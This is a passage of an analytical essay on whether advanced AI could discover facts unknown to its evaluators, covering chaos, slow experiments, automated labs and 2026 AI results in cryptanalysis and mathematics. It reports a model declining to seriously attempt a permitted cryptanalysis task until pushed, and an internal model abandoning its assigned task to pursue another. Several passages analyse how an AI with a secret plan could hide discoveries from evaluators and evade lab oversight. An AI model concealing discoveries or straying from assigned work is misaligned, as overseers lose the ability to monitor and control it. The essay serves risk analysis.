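AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simple case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each two centimetres in radius and five centimetres from the next. A small error in where the ball hits a disk changes the angle at which it leaves, and the error widens on the way to the next disk, growing at least fivefold with each bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10^-10 metres, becomes

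10^-10 × 5^12 metres ≈ 2.4 centimetres

after 12 bounces, so the ball may miss the next disk altogether. Ten times the precision would buy about 1.4 more bounces.

AI Impacts treats the width of an atom as the best precision that quantum mechanics allows. This limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball, since LIGO detects mirror movements much smaller than the width of a proton. But even a billion times more precision would extend the prediction by only 13 bounces.

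Some features of chaotic systems can still be forecast. People can't predict London's weather on a given day next year, but they can predict that July will be warmer than January, and a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that we have missed. It could also avoid chaos, as professional pinball players do when they catch the ball with the flippers and aim it up ramps where they know what it will do. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at the forum LessWrong argues that an AI could likewise choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable things.

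*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* objects that the argument would apply equally well to humans, who plan in spite of chaos. Showing that an AI could do little better than people would require showing that people have already found most of the world's predictable structure. It is also possible to control a chaotic system instead of predicting it. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but fast vibration can hold it upright. These replies are convincing for general planning, but chaos is a more serious obstacle to plans that need a particular person, market or storm to do a particular thing weeks later. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make it hard for an AI to control someone precisely for long.

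### Discoveries in the library

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found a possible treatment for Raynaud's disease by reading published papers. In this disease, cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers close up. Some papers reported that patients tended to have unusually thick blood and sticky platelets, and others reported that fish oil thinned the blood and made platelets less sticky. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other, and nobody had published the obvious conclusion that fish oil might help. Swanson called such unnoticed connections "undiscovered public knowledge".

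Three years later, doctors published a trial of fish oil in 32 patients. The oil delayed attacks in people whose Raynaud's had no other cause, but not in those whose Raynaud's was caused by another disease. Swanson's reading had therefore produced a good hypothesis, and the trial showed which patients it applied to. In 1988 he linked magnesium to migraine in a similar way, and trials of magnesium as a treatment have had mixed results.

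A reader with time to read everything could do much more of this. Even 10,000 medical topics make about 50 million pairs, and people have examined very few of them. Most pairs lead nowhere, so the main task is to recognise the promising ones. AI systems have since begun to look for unknown enzyme systems in public DNA databases.

Old data can also contain a pattern too complicated for people to find. By 2020, biologists had spent half a century measuring the shapes of about 170,000 proteins. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from these to predict the shapes of many others, often about as accurately as an experiment could. Kelly had treated protein folding as part of an absurd scenario. He was wrong to doubt that a machine could solve much of it from existing results, though he was right that those results had taken decades of laboratory work.

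### Predictions that came first

Dmitri Mendeleev predicted the properties of gallium from a gap in his periodic table, including a density of about 6 grams per cubic centimetre. When Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran isolated the metal in 1875, he measured 4.7. Mendeleev suggested that the sample was impure, and a purer one gave 5.9.

Topological insulators are a modern case. These materials are insulators inside but conduct along their edges or surfaces, even when they contain ordinary impurities. Charles Kane and Eugene Mele predicted the effect in graphene in 2005, but it turned out to be far too weak there to observe. In 2006 Andrei Bernevig, Taylor Hughes and Shoucheng Zhang calculated that a layer of mercury telluride more than about six nanometres thick should show it. A group in Würzburg that already knew how to grow such layers confirmed this the next year. Physicists had had the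 basic theory of electrons in crystals since around 1930, so they could in principle have made the prediction more than 70 years earlier.

Theorists also predicted hydrogen-rich superconductors before experiments confirmed them. In 2014 a group in China calculated that a compound of sulphur and hydrogen should superconduct at up to about 204 kelvin under very high pressure. A year later, Mikhail Eremets and colleagues in Mainz measured 203 kelvin at about 1.5 million atmospheres. In 2017 theorists predicted about 280 kelvin for a compound of lanthanum and hydrogen, and two laboratories soon measured between 250 and 260 kelvin.

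Bednorz and Müller, by contrast, found the copper oxides by making them. The hydrogen compounds were easier to predict because they superconduct through vibrations of their atoms, a mechanism that physicists have understood since 1957 and can calculate fairly well. Physicists still have no agreed theory for the copper oxides. Successful predictions are easier to remember than failures, so we cannot infer from these cases how often a new prediction will be right.

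### How well AI predicts experiments

Researchers have begun to measure this by asking AI systems to predict the results of experiments they have not seen. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) used 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome impossible to predict without the experiment, and about 80% when they thought it easy. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. Knowing which outcomes it can predict matters for an AI that has to decide which experiments to skip. However, the study tested models from late 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

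*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems in November 2026, letting them search the web, write code and run simulations for up to eight hours. Each task was to rank a set of experiments by outcome, such as a reaction's yield. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 0.478, but completed only 44 because of safety refusals. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431. Across all the systems, a typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing.

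These scores may understate what the systems can do, because Tu and colleagues left out experiments that follow a simple trend and chose tasks partly by how difficult GPT-6 Astra found them. They did not apply this selection to their 16 tasks from unpublished experiments. On those tasks, 12 of the 13 systems did better than chance, although they could not have read the answers. Scores varied widely with the property tested. Every system scored at least 0.89 on how well ten battery electrolytes conduct, but none scored above 0.07 on the range of voltages that eight of them can withstand.

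GPT-6 Astra scored no better at its highest effort setting, even though it ran for about five times as long. The systems also agreed with one another much more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), which suggests that they shared wrong assumptions. For example, they often assumed that a result would rise or fall steadily with temperature or concentration. Their simulations were often of quantities that were easy to compute but did not determine the outcome. Their estimates of their own scores were too high and almost unrelated to their actual scores. These results fit Kelly's view better than Yudkowsky's, but they come from systems that are still worse at research than the best people.

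### Cells

Predicting what a living cell will do is harder still. Biologists can switch off one gene and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. A "virtual cell" is a model that predicts those changes for genes that nobody has switched off yet. The roughly 20,000 human genes form about 200 million pairs, far more than laboratories can test. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, found that none of the seven deep-learning models they tested did better than deliberately simple methods.

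Many papers had reported much higher scores. Gao (2026), in *The Delta Gap*, shows how this can happen with GEARS, a widely used model from 2023. For 509 genes it had not seen switched off, its predictions of overall gene activity had a correlation of 0.977 with the measurements. But most genes hardly respond, so a model that predicts no change at all would also do very well. These genes are like the webcam's apple, because good and bad theories agree about them. Gao therefore compared only the predicted and measured changes:

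| Method | Correlation with the actual change |
|---|---|
| GEARS | 0.076 |
| GEARS retrained to predict changes | 0.179 |
| The retrained model combined with results from similar experiments | 0.217 |
| The same average change, whichever gene is switched off | 0.267 |
| An average of the most similar past experiments, chosen with knowledge of the answer | 0.592 |

The method in the last row can't be used in practice, because it requires the results it is supposed to predict. But it shows that past experiments contain much more information about the new ones than GEARS extracted, as Yudkowsky would expect.

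Other tests had similar results. In *VCBench*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that complex models did not consistently outperform simple ones on unfamiliar cells, genes or drugs. More relevant training data did help the models predict the effects of altering a new pair of genes at once: they got the direction of the strongest effects wrong 36% of the time if neither gene had appeared in their training data, and 23% if both had. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* calls it an open question whether large models outperform simple ones, because the large models do better on some measures in newer tests.

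### Which discoveries need a laboratory?

Yudkowsky is right about sciences in which people have a reliable theory they can compute with, or many measurements of the same kind of thing. Mercury, the hydrogen-rich superconductors and the shapes of proteins are examples, and it would be surprising if people had already found everything in these sciences. Kelly and Pinker are right about living cells, and about most things for which the theory is unusable and there are few data. They are also right that a prediction usually needs a test before anyone can rely on it.

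An AI with a secret plan would need that reliability more than a scientist does, since a failed attempt could expose it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers put great effort into getting a space probe right before launch because they cannot experiment cheaply afterwards. But those engineers spend years testing the parts on Earth. Evaluators who control what an AI can order, build and measure could notice tests like these. They would be much less likely to notice the discovery itself if, like Swanson's, it came from reading two sets of published papers.

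## How slow are the experiments, and in which sciences?

A microbiologist who wants to know whether a bacterium can live on a new sugar has to wait for it to grow, whereas a mathematician can find out whether a proof is correct just by checking it. An AI that needed results like the microbiologist's would also have to wait, however fast it could think, and several writers have argued that such waits will limit even a very capable system.

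Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broad version of this claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but slowly. They argue that inventing a method is quick compared with turning it into working products and getting people to adopt them. Where mistakes have serious consequences, developers have to learn gradually from real use, as the makers of self-driving cars have done. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, and would still do so even if AIs improved themselves. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that gradual early effects do not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

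Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about changes that need many people's cooperation, such as new medicines. But the argument about unknown facts could hold with just one useful fact that the evaluators lacked. If that fact concerned the computer the AI ran on, the AI could use it during testing, before anyone had adopted a technology based on it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects much faster progress, with AI fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, but he lists similar limits in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Cells and animals live at their own pace, some sciences lack data, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, people restrict what anyone may do, and nothing can break the laws of physics. He thinks these limits will constrain progress most at first, and that AI will gradually find ways around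 many of them.

### What waiting does to speed

Suppose that a share f of a project's time is waiting that no amount of thought can shorten, and that an AI does everything else s times faster. The project then takes a fraction f + (1 − f)/s of its original time, so

speed-up = 1 / [f + (1 − f)/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. If waiting takes up 20% of a project, even an infinitely fast thinker can finish it only five times faster. With s at 10 the project goes 3.6 times faster, and with s at 1,000 it goes 4.98 times faster, so thinking a hundred times faster speeds up the project by a further factor of only 1.4. The formula gives Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology if thought is infinitely fast and about 10% of the work is unavoidable waiting.

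His company, Anthropic, has since published more detailed estimates in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which analyses 207,000 research sessions and models what would happen if AI took over more of the work. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report on the study, gives the results. If AI did everything except the physical work, scientific output would rise 15 to 16 times in some computational fields, but only three to four times in biology, chemistry and materials science, where physical tasks take about 40% of researchers' time. The simple bound for f = 40% is even lower, at 2.5. The model may exceed this bound because it holds the research budget constant, so money saved on thinking can pay for more laboratory work. With AI's current abilities, the model gives a factor of about two in computing and 1.41 in chemistry. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026) points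 out that the researchers offer these figures as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts.

### Changing the experiment

The arithmetic is right, but researchers can change f by changing the experiments. Suppose a chemist plans 12 two-week experiments, one after another, and six weeks of thinking. Waiting takes 24 of the 30 weeks, so f is 80% and faster thinking can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1.25. If the chemist runs the experiments in three batches of four, waiting takes only six weeks, so an infinitely fast thinker could finish in six weeks instead of the original 30. Batching needs more equipment, and it wastes some experiments because the chemist has to choose all four in a batch before seeing any of their results.

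A better experimental design can also produce more data without taking longer. In 2025 chemists at North Carolina State University described an automated system that makes tiny semiconductor crystals in a flowing liquid. The usual procedure is to set the ingredients, wait for the reaction to finish and take one measurement. Instead, the chemists varied the ingredients continuously and measured every half second, which gave them at least ten times as much data in the same time.

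Running tests in parallel helps much less when each test depends on earlier results. Thompson's search for a tone detector went through 5,000 generations of 50 circuits. If each test had taken 20 hours instead of five seconds, the search would have taken more than 11 years even if he had tested all 50 circuits in a generation at once, because each generation depended on the previous one's scores.

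Economists have a formula for inputs that can partly replace each other, called the constant elasticity of substitution function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the formula to AI research, where the experiments are mostly training runs. Y is the pace of progress, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of thought that goes into them, all measured relative to today. α is the weight given to K, and ρ measures how easily thought can replace experiments. If ρ is below zero and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as L grows, so the pace can never exceed α^(1/ρ).

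The 1/f bound is a special case. When ρ is −1 and K is 1, the formula becomes Y = 1/[α + (1 − α)/L], which is Amdahl's law with α as the share of waiting and L as the speed of thought. As ρ rises towards zero, thought can make up for more of the missing experiments. With α at one half, as Forethought assumes, the formula gives these results:

| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times as much thought | Pace with unlimited thought |
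|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, used this reasoning to argue against the idea that AIs could improve AI software ever faster without more hardware. In the passage Forethought quotes, Epoch says that nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it uses one from American factories. Economists' measurements of how well machines and workers replace each other there correspond to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, progress could never be more than about six times faster than today, however good the researchers were.

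Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling. The factory estimates come from cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varied by a factor of about two, so applying them to a factor of thousands is little better than a guess. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Over longer periods ρ tends to come out closer to zero, perhaps because people reorganise production to suit whatever they have most of, and fast-thinking AIs might do this in days. An AI that makes its algorithms twice as efficient can also run twice as many experiments on the same computers. Forethought estimates that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, and that the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, is 10 to 40%.

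The width of Forethought's own range suggests that these points do more to discredit Epoch's number than to establish a better one. They also apply unevenly outside AI research. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments on algorithms, but microbiologists can't make bacteria grow faster just by understanding them better. They can switch to a faster-growing species, and some have proposed replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, with a marine bacterium that takes about ten. That would halve the wait, but no known bacterium would shorten it a thousandfold.

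### From seconds to decades

These limits matter more in some sciences than in others. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* contrasts a proof, which a mathematician can check against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which someone has to test in a living system. Cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, is nearly as quick as mathematics. When cryptanalysts need an experiment, they run the cipher, which an ordinary computer can do millions of times a second.

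Experiments on computer hardware are almost as convenient for an AI, because it already runs on such hardware. Kim and colleagues' Rowhammer test would take 4.7 hours on a small memory module.

In microbiology, *E. coli* forms visible colonies overnight, but the bacterium that causes tuberculosis needs three to six weeks. In surface chemistry at 4 kelvin, preparation takes much of the time. CBN Nano's researchers can repeat a step many times once they have a probe and a good set of tool molecules in the microscope. But making a new kind of tool molecule can take weeks, and a laboratory that has to open its vacuum chamber usually bakes it for a day or more to drive out water and then cools the microscope again. Moriarty's group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images.

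Structural biology used to be a slow science. Finding the shape of one protein with X-rays can take years and cost about $100,000, according to *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), and a public database now offers 200 million predicted shapes for free. Once the slow experiments had supplied enough training data, f fell close to zero for many proteins.

Trials on people are slower still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses drug discovery to illustrate why having many AI-generated ideas does not automatically lead to progress. Thomas Moore and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the median trial supporting a new drug's approval in the United States cost $19 million. Weak drugs add to the time and cost because a drug with half the effect needs about four times as many patients to show that it works. The main trial of Pfizer's Covid vaccine produced a clear answer in under four months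 in 2020 because the vaccine worked very well and more than 40,000 people took part while the virus was spreading fast. Even a trial designed like that could not show in four months whether a drug causes cancer after ten years.

Particle physicists may have to build the instrument first. CERN approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it first collided protons in 2009.

| Field | Typical trial | Time | Cost |
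|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Checking a formal proof by computer | Seconds to hours | Computing time |
| Computer hardware | Hammering every row of a small memory module | 4.7 hours | Electricity |
| Microbiology | Growing colonies of *E. coli* | Overnight | A few dollars |
| Microbiology | Growing colonies of the tuberculosis bacterium | 3–6 weeks | A few dollars, plus a secure laboratory |
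| Surface chemistry at 4 K | Preparing and testing a new tool | Days to weeks | Time on an instrument worth hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Structural biology | Finding one protein's shape with X-rays | Up to years | About $100,000 |
| Medicine | A trial to support a drug's approval | Months to years | About $19 million |
| Particle physics | Building a new collider | About 15 years | Billions of dollars |

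### What automated laboratories have achieved

An automated laboratory might remove much of the waiting for the experiments in the middle of this table. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks tested the idea by connecting the language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. They chose cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture that contains the insides of broken-up bacteria but no living cells. The mixture has dozens of interacting ingredients, so biologists find it hard to improve by reasoning alone.

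Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the system in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of tiny reactions, each plate holding 78 mixtures in four copies. Software checked that the designs were complete and that the robots could carry them out. The robots combined the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly they glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then read the results and designed the next round. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives higher totals of more than 36,000 mixtures and 580 plates.

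The best mixture made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The saving came about equally from a cheaper mixture, which costs roughly $1,280 a litre compared with $1,676 before, and from a 27% higher yield of protein per litre. The comparison relies on the yield that the previous record-holders reported from their own laboratory, and OpenAI acknowledges that the result covers only one protein and one type of mixture.

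GPT-5 contributed by suggesting, before it had seen the record-holders' paper, several of the cheap ingredients that had been critical to their success. Before the fourth round, people gave the model internet access, data-analysis tools and that paper, and they also switched to a different DNA design and a better way of preparing the bacterial extract. Costs then fell sharply, but because these changes came together, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to the model.

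The timing matters more for the 1/f bound than the savings do. Six rounds of 20 hours come to five days. If all the plates in a round had gone into the incubators together, the chemistry would have taken less than 3% of the six months, which would allow a speed-up of more than thirtyfold. Much of the remaining delay arose because people had to reformulate solutions that the robots could not dispense accurately, buy new ingredients, and sometimes leave plates longer than planned when the laboratory was busy. They could not buy most of the enzymes that GPT-5 suggested. They also hand-filled the tubes that gave the record result.

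A few months earlier, OpenAI had reported a larger gain with less automation. OpenAI and the company Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to propose changes to a standard procedure for copying DNA in bacteria, and people carried out the experiments. The changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The robots' main advantage was that they could test more mixtures, which matters most when nobody can predict which will work.

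Robots can't yet run most biology experiments. James Zou, who builds AI systems for research at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can handle only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. These laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers.

### More ideas than anyone can test

If thinking gets faster but experiments do not, untested ideas should pile up. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage over the past two years. On average, they thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week.

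The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many keen users of AI, and they were reporting impressions. A backlog can also grow because AI produces many poor ideas, in which case it would be little evidence of how fast laboratories work. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many deserve a test. Nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. About a third did in the physical sciences and engineering, so even in those fields most scientists felt more constrained by something else.

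Of those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking a result often means running the experiment. In *Could AI slow science?*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that gains for individual scientists may not speed up science as a whole. However, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) report in *Science at the Frontier* that 98% of the ChatGPT users who answered their survey expect it to speed up discovery in their field.

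As the backlog of untested ideas grows, it matters more which ones are tested. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the problem becomes choosing which ideas to simulate or test in the laboratory. If a laboratory can test 100 ideas a year and one idea in 1,000 is right, it will make a discovery about once a decade. If an AI could pick out ideas of which one in ten was right, the same laboratory would make about ten discoveries a year. The systems that Tu and colleagues tested were poor at knowing when their own predictions were right, so they could not yet do this reliably. A superhuman system presumably could, and it would then get far more from slow experiments than today's scientists do.

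### Where slowness protects evaluators

The need for experiments is a strong objection to premise 2 in medicine and particle physics. People would notice an AI trying to run a clinical trial or build a collider, even if they did not understand the theory behind it. The objection is also fairly strong for a technology such as Drexler's nanofactory, because the work needs many tools that do not exist yet, and each takes days or weeks to prepare.

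Slow experiments do little to limit a superhuman AI in mathematics, cryptanalysis and computer hardware, or wherever the answer can be worked out from existing measurements, as the shapes of proteins were.

Microbiology experiments fall between these extremes in speed. At one round a day, 30 rounds take a month, which is not a great obstacle to an AI with access to a laboratory. The evaluators' protection is that somebody has to give the AI that access. An automated laboratory provides it, but also keeps a record of every mixture the AI orders. However, a reviewer who spent one minute on each of the 29,527 mixtures in the Ginkgo experiment would need about 12 working weeks, and would still have to recognise a mixture that served a purpose other than the stated one.

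## What has AI already discovered that its evaluators did not know?

Premise 2, that AI could find useful regularities before people did, was a prediction when Yudkowsky wrote *AGI Ruin* in 2022. In 2026, AI systems found several facts that specialists had looked for and missed. Most of these facts are in mathematics and cryptography, where tests are quick.

### HAWK

The clearest case is HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets people prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK's designers entered it in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. By May 2026 it had survived two years of expert review and was one of nine schemes left in the competition.

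HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points, in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Its designers start from a simple lattice and disguise it with a secret transformation. Anyone who could find the transformation could forge signatures, but the time the known methods take grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had proved that an attacker could roughly halve that number by finding an extra symmetry, another way of moving the lattice onto itself. They did not know whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice.

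*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a team of agents, all running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, found a cryptographic weakness. The agents read the published research and tested ideas with mathematical software. One agent dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but a second made it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave only practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

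Checking the result was easy. The program recovered a working key for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a target, and used it to sign a message that NIST's reference software accepted. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time as three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, and these estimates of the work an attacker needs:

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
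| HAWK-256, the practice target | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic describes this as halving HAWK's key strength. The size of the lattice problem an attacker has to solve did halve, but the exponents in the table fell by only 28% to 41%. The two full-size versions are still far too hard to attack. But HAWK's appeal was its efficiency, and its designers concluded that doubling its parameters to restore the lost security would make it uncompetitive. The designers, who had known about the attack since June, withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published, and NIST now lists it as withdrawn.

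The AI was not far ahead of the experts. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks came very close and that a person reached similar results later that week. NIST's reviewers and the designers had most of what they needed to find the weakness, yet HAWK was still in the competition. For premise 4, the fact that they missed the weakness matters more than how close they came to finding it.

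AI also showed that an attack devised by people would not work. In June 2026 another team proposed an attack that would have broken HAWK completely if four plausible assumptions held. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes testing it with two commercial models over 48 hours, using perhaps a few hundred prompts. The team expected that doubling the size of the problem would multiply the number of attempts needed by about eight. In the tests, a quantity closely related to that number grew about 360-fold, so one of the assumptions was almost certainly false. Cong Ling, a member of the team, wrote afterwards that AI had outpaced them twice, since the team had also been working on ways to reduce HAWK's dimensions.

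### A task the model thought impossible

Anthropic's second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 encrypts data in ten rounds, and cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview sped up the best known attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack is still completely impractical because it requires the encryptions of about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker.

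At first Claude did not seriously try, reporting that there was nothing easy to find in such a heavily studied cipher and suggesting a different target. The researcher replied that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve" and need a lot of prompting. Claude then rewrote its working instructions to look for new ideas. Over the next three days it needed three more messages, one of them to keep it from switching to a different cipher. In the messages that Anthropic published, the researcher gave no cryptographic hints and only pushed Claude to keep going and meet a higher standard.

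An evaluator who had asked once would have recorded that the model could not improve on the best attack. The HAWK run points the same way, since a test that used only the first agent might have ended when that agent gave up. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 50 attempts will succeed at least once about 92% of the time. Someone who can make 50 attempts therefore has access to an ability that a single test would probably miss.

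Pressing a model also produces more wrong answers, which somebody has to check. The model took about a week to produce the AES attack. Nobody could run the attack from beginning to end, so two researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month convincing themselves that it was right.

CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark of 191 tasks, gives a better idea of how common such results are than the famous cases do. The Hacker News reports that five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in its easier tier. In the harder tier, each model broke between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes.

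### Two problems that were supposed to stay hard

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input, n. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two of n places, and the textbook method takes about n³ steps. After decades of attempts, nobody had lowered either exponent, so researchers hypothesized that neither could be lowered and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

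Both hypotheses are false, although experts had relied on the limits they set. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) uses an algorithm that Claude discovered to lower the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The gain has no practical use. Even for a billion numbers, the 3SUM speedup of n^0.0008 is only a factor of about 1.02, and the new method has enormous fixed overhead.

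The central step is multiplying two tables of numbers, one with N rows and D columns and the other with D rows and N columns, where D is much smaller than N. The product has N² entries. Suppose only N²/√D of them are wanted. Computing them one by one takes D steps each, or N²√D in total. A method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982 computes all the entries in about N² steps. Claude's algorithm follows Coppersmith's method but skips every step that affects only unwanted entries, and so takes about N²/D^0.063 steps.

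This saving comes from special features of an identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Earlier researchers had shown how to convert 3SUM and shortest paths into this kind of table problem, in order to argue that the table problem was hard. The same conversions now turn a fast solution to the table problem into fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths.

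An Anthropic employee told an internal Claude model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that assume a related problem is hard. Without being asked, the model instead found an algorithm that undermines this assumption. The session ran to 16 million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with no human input. An evaluator who had read the request would have had no reason to expect such an algorithm, and a test of whether the model could improve the constructions would not have measured its ability to find one.

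Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified the algorithm, strengthened it, and worked out more of its consequences. Another Anthropic model wrote a version of the main proofs for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. People have since found a shorter proof, in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026).

### Weaknesses in internet encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so they are unknown consequences in the sense used here. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's new standards for resisting quantum computers.

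Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods. Outsiders therefore can't check this case as they can check HAWK, or tell how much the people involved contributed. Indirect evidence suggests that the companies take it seriously. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly advised an immediate move to those standards.

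VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the government also asked the companies to pause this research. He names no sources and writes that it is unclear whether all the companies did. He also reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. The New York Times reported that the agency wanted any further work limited to a small team coordinating with it, according to a December 2026 summary on the news site Digg. The joint statement announced no pause, but it said that the companies had restricted access to the findings.

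This case comes closest to the danger in the argument because the cryptography in the joint statement is in use, whereas HAWK protected nobody's data. A system that discovered such a weakness and did not report it might eventually get past protections that its evaluators believed were sound. In this case, the companies learned of the weaknesses before releasing the models because they were testing for this ability.

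### New ideas or old ones?

In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study with much less favorable results, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

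These results are compatible with the discoveries. Epoch's tasks called for judgment, and no program could check whether a model had succeeded. In the HAWK run, by contrast, the agents could test every idea and keep working for 60 hours. The models' reliance on first attempts also matches what happened with AES before the researcher intervened.

An AI that mostly reuses existing ideas can still discover things nobody knows. The HAWK attack and the 3SUM algorithm both consist mostly of old ideas, but nobody had known the results, and the same was true of Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease. For a system acting on its own, poor judgment is a more serious weakness than reliance on existing ideas, because the system may trust a discovery that is wrong.

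Some results do seem to contain new ideas. In August 2026, a research version of Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. It proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the Riemann hypothesis puts all of them, up from 41.6%. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea, which this new result seems to provide". Two mathematicians at Anthropic checked the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude wrote a proof that a computer could verify.

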